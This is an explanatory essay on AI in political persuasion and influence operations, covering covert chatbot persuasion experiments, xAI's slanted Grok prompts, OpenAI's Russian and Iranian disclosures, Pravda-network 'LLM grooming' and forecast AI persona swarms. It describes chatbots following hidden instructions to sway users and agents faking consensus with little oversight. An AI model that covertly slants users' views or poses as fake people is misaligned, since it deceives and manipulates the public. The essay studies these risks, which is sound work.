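Users noticed the change because Grok brought up South Africa where it was irrelevant. A slant in its answers to political questions would be harder to spot. The New York Times looked for one by running Grok with the system prompts xAI had used at different times and asking each version the same 41 questions. By 11 July 2025, changes to the prompts had moved more than half of the answers to the right, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers to the political right*. A version for businesses, which runs without those prompts, gave much more neutral answers. The test shows how easily an owner can tilt a chatbot, but it didn't measure whether the answers changed readers' minds.

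### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot to test covert persuasion. They emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. The chatbot worked much like ChatGPT, with web search, file uploads and a voice mode, and participants could import their preferences from the chatbot they normally used. The researchers paid participants to try it for four weeks on tasks such as planning trips, so that they would become familiar with it. Average trust in the chatbot rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

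The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 active participants to three groups for eight weeks, from early August to late September 2026. Participants in all three groups also had a short conversation with a second chatbot during the final survey.

| Group | Participants | Chatbot during the eight weeks | Conversation in the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 1,106 | Ordinary | Impressions of autumn |
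| Covert | 1,422 | Argued against the participant's view on basic income when it could | Impressions of autumn |
| Overt | 632 | Ordinary | Openly argued against the participant's view on basic income |

Universal basic income is a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone. Velez and colleagues chose it because few Americans have firm opinions about it, and because a chatbot can bring it up naturally when answering ordinary questions about jobs, money or automation. AI developers have also shown interest in the policy, so it is believable that one of them would promote it.

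The hidden instruction told the chatbot to make its case in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation, and only where it fitted. If the mention came in the last paragraph of a reply and a second AI model judged it forced, the system deleted the paragraph before the participant saw it. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

### The subject rarely came up

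Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter the topic, but after five weeks only a third had. For all three groups, they then added an economic news story to each user's daily digest and put suggested questions about money and the economy on the home page. By the end, 60% of the covert group had seen the chatbot mention basic income. The researchers estimate that reaching 60% without the changes would have taken another 11 weeks.

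Many of these mentions were weak. When the chatbot was supposed to argue against basic income, it often began by acknowledging the policy's benefits. Only 44% of the covert group had a conversation in which the chatbot clearly argued its assigned side. The average was 1.2 such conversations per person over the eight weeks, and the arguments were short.

The chatbot would have had even fewer opportunities for persuasion on most other political subjects. Participants asked about economic problems in 1.8% of conversations, the war in Iran in 0.7%, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%.

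### What the experiment found

The main measure combined three questions about basic income. Velez and colleagues report changes in units of standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely answers spread around the average. They also treated one question, on a payment of $1,500 a month, as if it were a ballot measure, counting support as a yes vote and everything else as a no.

| Measure | Covert, eight weeks | Overt, one conversation |
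|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.00 to 0.07 SD | 0.31 to 0.41 SD |
| Shift on the five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Shift in the imagined vote | 1 pp | 21 pp |
| 95% confidence interval | −1.6 to 3.7 pp | 16.9 to 24.9 pp |

The overt conversation moved opinion about ten times as much as the covert one. The covert effect was statistically significant on a preregistered test for movement in the intended direction only, but the lower end of its interval is almost exactly zero. In the imagined vote, the best estimate is a gain of one point, with an interval from a small loss to a gain of nearly four points. The experiment therefore can't rule out either no effect or an effect large enough to decide many elections.

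Low exposure explains only part of the gap. Among people who took the final survey, being in the covert group raised the chance of having received at least one argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the effect of 0.034 SD by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 SD on those who received one, which is still only a fifth of the overt effect. The covert arguments were also much shorter, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in overt conversations.

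More exposure didn't seem to make the chatbot more persuasive either. The researchers used each participant's earlier chats to predict how many openings for persuasion they would give the chatbot. The chatbot tried to persuade the third with the most predicted openings in 2.4 times as many conversations as the third with the fewest, but their views did not shift more. Even they averaged fewer than two such conversations, so we can infer little about the effect of twenty or fifty.

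### Do survey experiments overstate the danger?

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracies, because chatbots can't force users into overtly persuasive conversations. Paying people to have a political conversation does hide how hard it is to start one. But the tenfold gap between the overt and covert effects exaggerates how much weaker covert persuasion is, because the researchers measured the overt effect right after the conversation, while many of the covert arguments came days or weeks before the survey.

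In the large British study of chatbot persuasion published in *Science*, about 40% of the effect remained after a month. If the overt effect in the field experiment faded at the same rate, it would fall to about 0.14 SD, four times the covert effect instead of ten. Participants who had given the chatbot an opening within a day of the final survey showed a covert effect of 0.10 SD, which also suggests fading, although they may have differed from the other participants in other ways. The researchers planned a second survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small.

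A pilot on the same platform is a bigger problem for Velez and colleagues' conclusion that a company would have to persuade openly to have a meaningful effect. In July, before the main experiment, they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For a random half, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to present social media as good for mental health. For the rest, it gave a balanced account. The slanted version moved opinion by 0.17 SD, about half as much as the overt conversation on basic income, so a hidden slant worked fairly well once people were discussing the subject.

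The risk therefore depends heavily on how often people bring up politics themselves, which they seldom do. In the last week of September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation. On the researchers' platform, 0.7% of conversations during the eight weeks concerned the midterms, or roughly one for every two participants. But nearly 6% of conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues more broadly. A company that wanted to influence opinion quietly would do better to slant its answers in those conversations than to insert political remarks into unrelated ones, such as requests for recipes.

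Several features of the main experiment made persuasion easier than usual. Opinions on basic income were probably easy to change, and the payments and suggested questions gave the chatbot extra opportunities to persuade. Other features made persuasion harder. Participants were using a research platform and knew they might encounter persuasive information, which may have made them wary. The chatbot could make its point only once per conversation, and the researchers had not trained it to persuade, although such training raised persuasiveness by up to half in the *Science* study.

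The platform used DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. Stronger models were available by the autumn, but that probably mattered less. In a separate test, each of the two changed opinions on basic income by more than half a standard deviation in a single open conversation. Both also usually followed a hidden instruction to persuade, with DeepSeek arguing its assigned side in 45 of 60 simulated exchanges and Claude in 53 of 60. Neither model's safeguards would have been much of an obstacle to a company that wanted to persuade people covertly.

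A company could also bias its chatbot's answers on many subjects for years. The weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect accumulated, but participants saw only about one argument every eight weeks, so it had little chance to. People may trust a chatbot they have relied on for years more than one they have used for three months. Nobody has tested covert persuasion by a chatbot over years of use, which is the largest gap in the evidence on covert persuasion.

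A slant applied to all users would be easier to detect than one aimed at a particular group, since outsiders can ask a chatbot the same questions repeatedly, as the New York Times did with Grok. But the researchers gave their chatbot different instructions for users with different opinions, and a company could do the same for, say, undecided voters in one state. Auditors would need accounts that looked like those voters' to detect this.

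Users may also notice. The covert group rated the platform as slightly more biased than the control group did, and said they were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it (differences of 0.11 to 0.12 SD). Velez and colleagues see this as a commercial cost that would deter companies. The cost looks small, because the covert group did not trust the platform measurably less or send significantly fewer messages.

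### From opinions to votes

A simple formula converts these effects into votes:

votes moved = voters × share reached × effect on those reached

In an election with 4 million voters, a chatbot that reached 5% of them would reach 200,000 people. The covert effect of 1 percentage point would move 2,000 of their votes, and the overt effect of 21 points would move 42,000. The confidence intervals range from a loss of 3,200 votes to a gain of 7,400 for the covert effect, and from a gain of 33,800 to 49,800 for the overt effect.

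In the covert persuasion calculation, the share of voters reached is the share who use the chatbot, while in the overt one it is the share who have the conversation. The 1-point estimate for covert persuasion is already an average over everyone assigned to the biased chatbot, including the 40% who never saw it mention basic income, so multiplying by 60% would count their lack of exposure twice.

The two are also unlikely to reach the same share of voters. If half of the 4 million voters used a biased chatbot, a 1-point effect would move 20,000 votes, while overt conversations with 1% of them would move 8,400. A company with a huge audience could therefore matter more than a campaign that persuades better but struggles to reach people.

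All of these figures are probably too high for a real election, because the chatbot in the experiment always argued against the participant's existing view. A company backing one side would gain no votes from the many users who already agreed with it.

Support for a policy in a survey is also much easier to change than a vote for a candidate. Most people have heard little about basic income, and their survey answers have no consequences for them. In a national election, they usually know the candidates and tend to support one party. When Rand and his colleagues had chatbots argue openly for Trump or Harris, the share of participants intending to vote for the chatbot's candidate rose by only about 2 points. Using 2 points instead of 21 in the formula reduces the estimate from 42,000 votes to 4,000.

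Some of the effect also wears off before polling day. In the American study, about a third of the shift in candidate preference remained after 41 days, which would leave roughly 1,300 of the 4,000 votes. The slant towards social media in the pilot faded from 0.17 SD to 0.10 after three weeks and 0.03 after nine, when the researchers could no longer distinguish it from zero.

Opponents can also rebut what a chatbot says. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which chatbots argued for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. The chatbots could strengthen or weaken belief in the theory, but later corrections reversed the increase. Telling the chatbots to use only accurate information also made them much worse at promoting conspiracies.

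These results are encouraging for countering overt persuasion, because a campaign knows what its opponent is arguing. They help less against covert persuasion, because a rival campaign can't correct an argument it doesn't know about, and the company that would have to restrict its chatbot to accurate claims may be the one doing the persuading.

### What it costs to reach a voter

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) examines the problem of reach in terms of cost. Kalla also worked on the field experiment, and both studies treat persuasion as two steps, in which a voter must first receive a message and then accept it.

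For the second step, Chen and colleagues ran two survey experiments with 10,417 people and found chatbots about as persuasive as videos made by human advocates. In the first experiment, chatbots and videos each raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points of that increase remained after five weeks.

The first step was to get people to talk with a chatbot. Adverts through Meta, Facebook's parent company, cost $3.68 for each person who typed at least one message, including the cost of running the model. Offering people $1 to take part brought this down to $2.64. On Prolific, a website where people take paid surveys, a conversation cost $2.39. If each conversation wins 0.05 votes, which is the effect after five weeks, a vote costs between $48 and $74.

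The comparison with video adverts needed another assumption, because people watch an advert more attentively in a survey than they do on YouTube. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the effect would remain in real life. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest, 1%, which reduces the effect from 5 points to 0.05. At $50 per thousand views, the adverts would cost $100 per vote.

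Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, and others have since reported that AI persuasion is cheaper than traditional methods, but this ranking depends on assumptions that heavily favour the chatbots. Chen and colleagues reduced the effect of the adverts by 99% but did not reduce the chatbots' effect at all. If the adverts kept 14% of their effect, which was the experts' median estimate, they would win votes for about $7 each. If the chatbots also kept only 14%, their cost would rise to between $340 and $530 per vote.

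Adverts may deserve a larger discount, because someone who types replies to a chatbot is paying attention and field experiments on campaign adverts usually find tiny effects. But 1% against 100% is an extreme choice, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overestimated the chatbots. Their participants on Prolific engaged more with the chatbot than those from Meta did. Newer models might bring the cost down. In their 2026 study of seven models, Chen and colleagues found that chatbots moved opinion on the same tuition policy about 50% more than an advert did. If that advantage lasted, it would cut the cost of a vote by about a third.

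The limits on scale are better established than the prices. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advert offering $1, only 73 (0.9%) sent the chatbot two or more messages. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so talking with all of them would win only about 5,500 votes nationwide. These figures fit the sceptics' argument that reaching voters is the hard part. But a company that runs a popular chatbot already has voters' attention for free, so the small covert effect still deserves some concern.

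### Do people accept political outreach by AI?

Campaigns without a chatbot of their own have to approach voters openly, and voters dislike the idea. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to imagine that a campaign wanted to talk with them about an issue they cared about. The scenario randomly varied whether they would talk with a person or a chatbot, and whether the aim was to inform or persuade them.

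In both countries, people found outreach by AI less acceptable than outreach by a person and more threatening to their freedom to form their own opinions. They also expected it to do less good, were more inclined to avoid the campaign in future, and thought worse of the organisation behind it. Outreach that aimed to persuade got similarly poor ratings whether a person or AI did it. But in the experiment, AI outreach did not clearly make people less willing to take part, so they may object to a chatbot in principle and still answer it.

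Knowing that they are talking with an AI also does not seem to make people harder to persuade. In their 2025 experiments, Chen and colleagues had the same chatbot introduce itself to some participants as an AI and to others as a human, and it was equally persuasive either way. A law requiring campaigns to disclose their chatbots might therefore damage the campaigns' reputations without making the conversations less effective.

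Some American campaigns tried chatbot persuasion in the 2026 midterms. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for the House in West Virginia, described himself as "personally pretty against AI" but still used chatbots to text voters, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). In one campaign, 1.7% of targeted voters replied to the chatbot. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites this figure as evidence that AI persuasion isn't working outside the laboratory. The figure is good evidence that reach is low, but it is less clear whether voters were avoiding AI, because many people ignore campaign texts from humans too. Between 10% and 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is at most about one in 300 of the voters targeted.

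## State influence operations that use AI

Governments trying to sway people abroad struggle as much as campaigns do to get attention, and they also have to hide their involvement. OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in the past two and a half years, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian, Iranian ChatGPT Influence Operations* (2026), and few of them found much of an audience. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two that did better, one run from Russia and one from Iran. Both used false fronts, which were organisations or journalists that only appeared independent.

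### A research centre in Latin America

OpenAI calls the Russian operation "Dark Clark", after Mia Clark, an invented person through whom the operators ran the Social Research Center. The centre presented itself as a platform for research on Indians living in Latin America and on India's relations with the region. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the centre hired local people who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. These employees wrote much of what the centre published. It published more than 60 articles, according to *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026). The operators may have published honest research on India to give the centre a respectable name they could use later.

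The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and AI produced little of what the public saw. They also used ChatGPT to translate and edit. A small part of their use was forging leaked documents and scripting fake audio recordings.

The hoax that travelled furthest began in May 2026, when the operators, by their own account, emailed schools while posing as the regional education authority in Lima, Peru, and told them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader of the Second World War era. Some Ukrainians admire Bandera, but many Poles revile him because his movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that a Peruvian outlet covered one such event at a school and a Polish outlet picked up the story. A far-right Polish member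 of the European Parliament then suggested barring Bandera's supporters from entering Poland.

The operators could have done all of this without AI. ChatGPT may have improved their Spanish, but people forged official letters long before it existed, and the schools had little reason to question an instruction that appeared to come from their own education authority.

The operators also spread fake recordings. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) describes one in which the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador seems to insult Ecuadorians. In another, released during anti-government protests in Bolivia in May, an employee of the state water company seems to say that the government is about to declare a state of emergency and cut off the water to La Paz. Such a rumour can do harm within hours, without changing anyone's political opinions, if people hoard water or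 join the protests. The Bolivian government denied the claim, so it had spread far enough to worry officials, but the denial doesn't show how many people believed it.

OpenAI learned about much of this from the operators' own reports, which recorded hoaxes that nobody had publicly traced to Russia. The operators seem to have worked from Russia, writing to ChatGPT in Russian and using VPNs to disguise their location because OpenAI doesn't allow access from there. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the operators had used AI as a shortcut and that "it helped get them caught".

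The record is not entirely reliable, because the operators exaggerated their successes and took credit for events they had nothing to do with. OpenAI confirmed that the Peruvian and Polish articles exist, but the claim that several schools followed the instructions and sent back photographs comes only from the operators' reports.

The operators also claimed credit for a fabricated story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. Others had already linked the story to Politology, an influence network that grew out of the operations of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group. According to leaked documents cited by Lautman, Russia's foreign intelligence service has taken over Politology. Dark Clark may therefore be part of Politology, or its operators may have claimed another group's work. OpenAI couldn't tell which, and didn't name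 any Russian agency.

### Seven invented journalists

The Iranian operators used AI more directly in what they published. They used ChatGPT to polish long English articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and to draft emails offering the articles to editors under seven invented names. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under those names in about a dozen outlets, dated from July 2025 to October 2026. Most of the outlets were small or medium-sized publications on international affairs.

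Some placements were more impressive than others. Middle East Monitor, a British site, published at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors, according to an NBC News count that NPR cites. But another persona posted in the community section of Daily Kos, a progressive American site, where anyone can sign up and staff don't review posts beforehand.

One of the outlets had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, but Johnson reports that the articles often drew few comments or reactions. The operators also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which hardly anyone noticed.

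A hundred articles in about 15 months is roughly one a month for each invented journalist. Two or three freelance writers could have managed that without AI, so the operation didn't depend on mass production. Linvill thinks AI instead improved the quality, making the writing authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which a similar Iranian operation would have found much harder a few years ago.

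The deception was mainly about who was writing. Even if an article were entirely accurate, readers who thought an independent journalist had written it would have been wrong about something important. OpenAI thought the activity looked like a commercial firm running a campaign for a client, but it couldn't identify either one. As with the Russians, OpenAI could see inside the accounts, including the drafts, pitches and internal reports.

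OpenAI wrote that both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age" and that AI made some of the work easier. It also found that operations which get their material into real news outlets tend to reach more people than those that rely on fake social media accounts. In 2024, Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, said in KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel* that AI increases output and improves translation but does not solve the main problem, which is distribution. The operations used false fronts to get others to distribute their material.

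### How investigators grade impact

OpenAI grades operations on a scale that Nimmo devised before he joined the company. In *The Breakout Scale*, Nimmo (2020) starts by noting that outsiders rarely know what an operation was trying to achieve. In 2016, for example, Russian trolls organised two opposing rallies on the same day in Houston. Fewer than a dozen people came to one and about 60 to the other, and nobody was hurt. When the trolls' role came to light, Nimmo and others assumed the operation had been a success, but the trolls may have been either pleased that anyone came or disappointed that there was no violence.

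Changes in public opinion are also almost impossible to measure while an operation is under way. Nimmo therefore proposed tracking how far a message spreads from where the operators first put it, which is easier to observe.

| Category | How far the message spreads | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | A burst of 15,000 tweets in 2017 that accused Polish protesters of being fake |
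| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or one community on several platforms | Spamouflage Dragon, a pro-Chinese network whose posts drew reactions only from its own accounts |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | The QAnon conspiracy theory before the press covered it |
| 4 | Mainstream media | An invented Iranian story about Qatar's World Cup, which Reuters briefly reported |
| 5 | Politicians, celebrities or other prominent people | Dark Clark |
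| 6 | A policy response, other concrete action or a call for violence | Russia's release of stolen Democratic Party emails in 2016, which led the party's chair to resign |

OpenAI put Dark Clark in Category 5 and had not disrupted an operation at that level before. It put the Iranian articles in Category 4 and the Iranian comments in Category 2.

Dark Clark's grade depends heavily on the Polish member of parliament's reaction to the Peruvian hoax. Without that reaction, the story would have been a Category 4. OpenAI's grade seems reasonable, since Nimmo mostly reserves the top of the scale for cases where decision-makers change policy. Someone could still argue for Category 6, because at least one school took concrete action by holding an event.

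The grades are very little evidence of whether an operation changed what people believe. The forged Slovak recording from 2023 would probably also be a Category 5, because a former justice minister shared it, yet nobody knows whether it changed any votes. Nimmo describes the scale as a measure of potential impact, but news stories about Category 5 operations tend to be less careful about distinguishing potential from actual impact.

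Johnson treats fact-checks and official denials as signs that an operation has broken through, which makes sense because governments don't usually deny claims that nobody has heard. But a denial may also stop people from believing the claim. The Bolivian government's response is therefore evidence that the fake recording spread, but also a reason to think it did less damage.

SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues for a much stricter standard, under which an operation has had an effect only if people behave differently from how they would have behaved without it. Investigators can rarely show this, but the evidence from the Peruvian hoax comes close. It is hard to believe that a school in Lima would have held an event featuring Bandera without being told to. The hoax therefore had a real effect, though only on a few schools. Nobody has measured whether it changed opinion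 in Peru and Poland, which most people would care about more.

The scale can also underrate an operation that avoids publicity. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* cites a case that Anthropic disclosed in April 2025, in which a firm used fake personas to promote its clients' political views by building relationships within online communities. An operation that won the trust of thirty officials on one platform and never went further would be a Category 1, although it might matter more than a hoax that made the news in two countries.

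### What the GoLaxy documents prove

OpenAI learns about influence operations from its users' accounts. Leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company, show what a firm in the influence-operations business offers its customers.

Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University found the 399 pages of GoLaxy documents, and The New York Times reported on them in August 2025. A disgruntled employee seems to have leaked them, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. They are now in the Vanderbilt Institute of National Security's archive, *The GoLaxy Documents*.

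The leaked documents are good evidence that GoLaxy developed and promoted a system for automated propaganda. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) describes its main product, the "GoPro Intelligent Propaganda System", which the company presented as a way for China to win arguments against the West. An institute of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded GoLaxy in 2010. The researchers told Defense One (2025) that the documents indicate that the company worked with senior intelligence, party and military bodies. There is no public confirmation that the government directly controls it.

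The documents also describe extensive data collection, but accounts of its scale differ. An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2026) lists 23 million Taiwanese household records, every sitting member of the US Congress and more than 4,000 other American public figures. The first reports in 2025 gave 117 members of Congress and over 2,000 other Americans. The discrepancy may come from different ways of counting, but it makes any single figure uncertain.

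Whether GoLaxy used the system successfully is much less certain. In an essay in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), Goldstein and Benson wrote that the company had already deployed its technology in Hong Kong and Taiwan, but that the documents only suggested it might be preparing to expand into the United States. GoLaxy denied building a bot network or doing any work on elections or Hong Kong. The denial is not very convincing, because the company removed references to its national security work from its website after The Times contacted it. But a company embarrassed about its government clients might do that whether or not its propaganda worked.

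Sales material is also a poor guide to performance. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) places GoLaxy among the contractors that carry out influence work for China, and contractors have a reason to promise more than they can deliver. The Russian operators exaggerated even in reports to their own superiors. Most of the GoLaxy documents are undated, and the rest are mainly from 2020, 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so many of the documents probably describe plans for AI far weaker than today's.

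A description of GoLaxy's product is not enough to grade it on the breakout scale, which would require posts, accounts and evidence of who responded to them. OpenAI had that kind of evidence for another Chinese operation, which criticised American data centres and tariffs. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) found no evidence that the operation had meaningfully spread beyond its own activity. GoLaxy may have performed differently, but the case is a reminder that state backing and AI tools don't guarantee an audience.

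### Efficiency and false consensus

Interviews by Daepp and colleagues in Taiwan and India also suggest that AI helps propagandists mainly by saving them work. In their account, Indian creators mostly wanted to persuade, and deception was neither the main reason people used AI nor the main way it had an effect. One political consultant said his team had made a picture of a candidate look like a cartoon because viewers who liked the message didn't care whether the image was real.

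In India, some creators used AI to vary the wording of coordinated posts. Fact-checkers and platforms can recognise a paid campaign when hundreds of accounts post the same text, but varied wording hides the coordination. Daepp and colleagues call the practice "AIPasta", after "copypasta", the older practice of copying and pasting text. AI also let small teams turn text into video, which is harder for fact-checkers to search and trace.

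In Taiwan, the biggest change may have been that AI helps operators avoid language mistakes. Errors in converting the simplified characters used in mainland China to Taiwan's traditional ones had long helped investigators spot foreign accounts. Ethan Tu, founder of the research organisation Taiwan AI Labs, described suspicious accounts that argued in Chinese on a Taiwanese forum while also arguing in good English about the United States. He thought real Taiwanese users couldn't have switched between the languages so quickly and so well.

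Much of this still counts as deception under the definition that Park and colleagues use. Daepp and colleagues reserve the term for false depictions of people and events, and call attempts to drown out some views and amplify others "distortion". But if one team writes 500 differently worded comments, readers may believe that 500 people hold the same opinion, which is the false belief the team intended to create. Daepp and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were more likely to see a real consensus in messages varied by AI than in identical ones. Their own finding is therefore best read as evidence against a narrow focus on deepfakes, and is less reassuring about deception in general.

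The study also provides little evidence about how state operators think. The only practitioners in it worked in India, mostly for themselves or for domestic clients. In Taiwan, where people did report state activity, the interviewees were defenders, who had to infer what the operators wanted. The two operations that OpenAI disclosed provide some of the missing evidence, and they fit the pattern fairly well. The Russian operators used AI mostly for office work, and the Iranian operators used it to write better English.

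### The Pravda network and LLM grooming

Some propaganda may be aimed at chatbots more than at people. The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages. It published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024, although few people visit the sites. Researchers at the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, suggested that the network's real audience might be AI systems. They called the tactic of publishing large amounts of text so that chatbots absorb or cite it "LLM grooming".

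This could work in two ways. A developer might include the articles in a model's training data, so that the model learns false claims as facts. Or a chatbot that searches the web might find the articles and rely on them in its answer.

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. For each claim, it gave every chatbot a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request to write something that promoted it. The chatbots repeated the false claims in about 33% of the 450 answers.

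*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), by Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, found far less of a problem. The researchers put 13 questions to four chatbots. Of the 416 answers, 5% repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, usually with a warning that the source was unverified or disputed. These references appeared mostly in data voids, subjects on which reliable outlets had published little, where a chatbot searching for an obscure false claim may find only the sites that invented it.

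The gap between 33% and 5% overstates how much the two studies disagree. NewsGuard included requests to write propaganda, and a chatbot that complies may only be following instructions, as it would if asked to write a villain's speech. The studies also used different chatbots and questions. A closer comparison is how often the answers pointed to Pravda sites. NewsGuard found links to the network's stories in 56 of 450 answers, or about 12%, which is fairly close to the other study's 8%.

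NewsGuard's test produced about 150 false answers, so most of them can't have included such a link. The claims in the answers without a link might have come from Pravda articles in the training data, Russian state media, social media or the wording of the question. NewsGuard's result is good evidence that chatbots repeat Russian falsehoods in response to certain prompts, but weak evidence that the Pravda network caused this.

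Data voids, or gaps in reliable coverage, better explain why chatbots link to Pravda sites. But someone who deliberately fills such a gap is still manipulating the chatbot, and may find it easier than competing with well-covered news. Researchers could test whether false claims reach chatbots through training data or web search by asking the same questions with search switched on and off. They would need to use false claims that appeared only on Pravda sites, so that a wrong answer could not have come from another source.

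A test from October 2026 involved American websites rather than Russian ones, but it shows that a chatbot may cite a site that has published only a few articles. NPR asked ChatGPT about competitive House races. In 19 answers, about half of the total, ChatGPT cited sites that posed as local news outlets and promoted Democratic candidates, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). One of them, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published just 16 stories, all about the same candidate. NPR couldn't find out who ran the sites.

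Sixteen articles is tiny compared with the Pravda network's millions, but local races get so little coverage that a few well-placed pages can become a chatbot's main source. This supports the data void explanation and suggests that the risk is greatest for narrow questions, such as where a candidate for Congress stands on housing, and smaller for the war in Ukraine, which thousands of journalists cover. However, the test measured citations, and a biased source can still be right about a candidate's policies.

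### The operations nobody finds

Everything known about state use of AI comes from detected operations, which are probably not typical. Dark Clark's operators helped expose themselves by entering details of their work into an American company's chatbot. More careful operators might write their own reports, or use an open model on their own computers, where no company can see what they type. Some already spread their work across several companies' products, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) noted, so each company sees only part of it.

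If skilled operations are harder to detect than clumsy ones, the known cases could greatly understate how common skilled operations are. In a made-up example, investigators have found 27 clumsy operations and three skilled ones, so 10% of the known operations are skilled. If they caught half of all clumsy operations but only one in ten skilled ones, the true totals are 54 clumsy and 30 skilled, and about 36% are skilled.

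The known cases may also be biased in the opposite direction, making influence operations look more effective than they usually are. An operation that gets into newspapers and provokes official denials attracts investigators, while hundreds of feeble ones may fail unnoticed. Nobody knows which bias is larger. OpenAI's cases all involve its own models, so they can't show what share of influence operations use AI. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can improve both the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns but treats their influence on public opinion as an open question.

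Investigators could better estimate how many influence operations AI companies catch by taking a random sample of suspicious stories or accounts, tracing as many as possible, and counting how many belonged to operations the companies had already reported. A large overlap would suggest that the companies catch most operations.

Exposing foreign influence operations has become harder in the United States, where the government has cut back its efforts to do so. In October 2024, a video appeared to show someone in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, tearing up postal ballots marked for Donald Trump. Within about a day, the FBI, the federal cybersecurity agency and the office of the Director of National Intelligence jointly announced that Russians had made it. In 2025, the Trump administration disbanded the FBI's task force on foreign influence, closed the State Department office that countered foreign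 disinformation and moved to dismantle the intelligence centre that coordinated work against foreign influence. Officials argued that such offices had censored Americans or could be misused against them.

AI companies can fill only part of the gap. OpenAI says it shared what it knew about the Russian and Iranian operations with the relevant authorities, but it can't force a rival to hand over records, which a government often can. If few foreign operations are discovered in the 2026 midterms, it could be because there were few or because fewer people were looking for them.

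## The forecast of autonomous groups of fake personas

In the state influence operations exposed so far, people were mostly in charge and used AI to help them write and translate. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, January 2026) forecasts that AI will take over much of the remaining work. In its scenario, one operator sets a goal and thousands of AI personas pursue it for months, joining communities and learning from how people respond. The article's 22 authors include computer scientists, psychologists, the journalist Maria Ressa and David Rand, whose team tested chatbots on American, Canadian and Polish voters. The article also proposes policies, but it reports no new experiment.

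### What makes a swarm

Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that:

- keep persistent identities and memories
- work towards shared goals while varying their tone and content
- adapt in real time to people and platforms
- need little human oversight
- can operate on several platforms.

Older botnets mostly repeated a message on a fixed schedule so that a platform's algorithm would treat it as popular. A swarm could instead run an account that chats about football in a town's Facebook group for a year and remembers the other members before asking whether postal ballots are safe. Hundreds of other accounts could raise the same doubt in different words.

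Schroeder and colleagues think autonomous groups of fake personas are feasible because of several advances. Agents can coordinate without waiting for orders, and software can map a social network to find communities that are open to a message. Varied slang, faces and posting times help agents avoid detectors that look for copied behaviour. Agents can also test many versions of a message and keep the ones that work. Since they never need to stop, they could stay in a community long enough to change how its members talk as well as what they think.

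### From fake consensus to emergency rule

Swarms would do harm mainly by faking consensus. People judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, so a swarm could plant the same view in groups that normally disagree and make it look like common ground. This would also undermine the "wisdom of crowds", the tendency of a group's combined judgment to beat an expert's. That tendency depends on people judging independently, and a thousand personas run by one operator contribute only one independent opinion.

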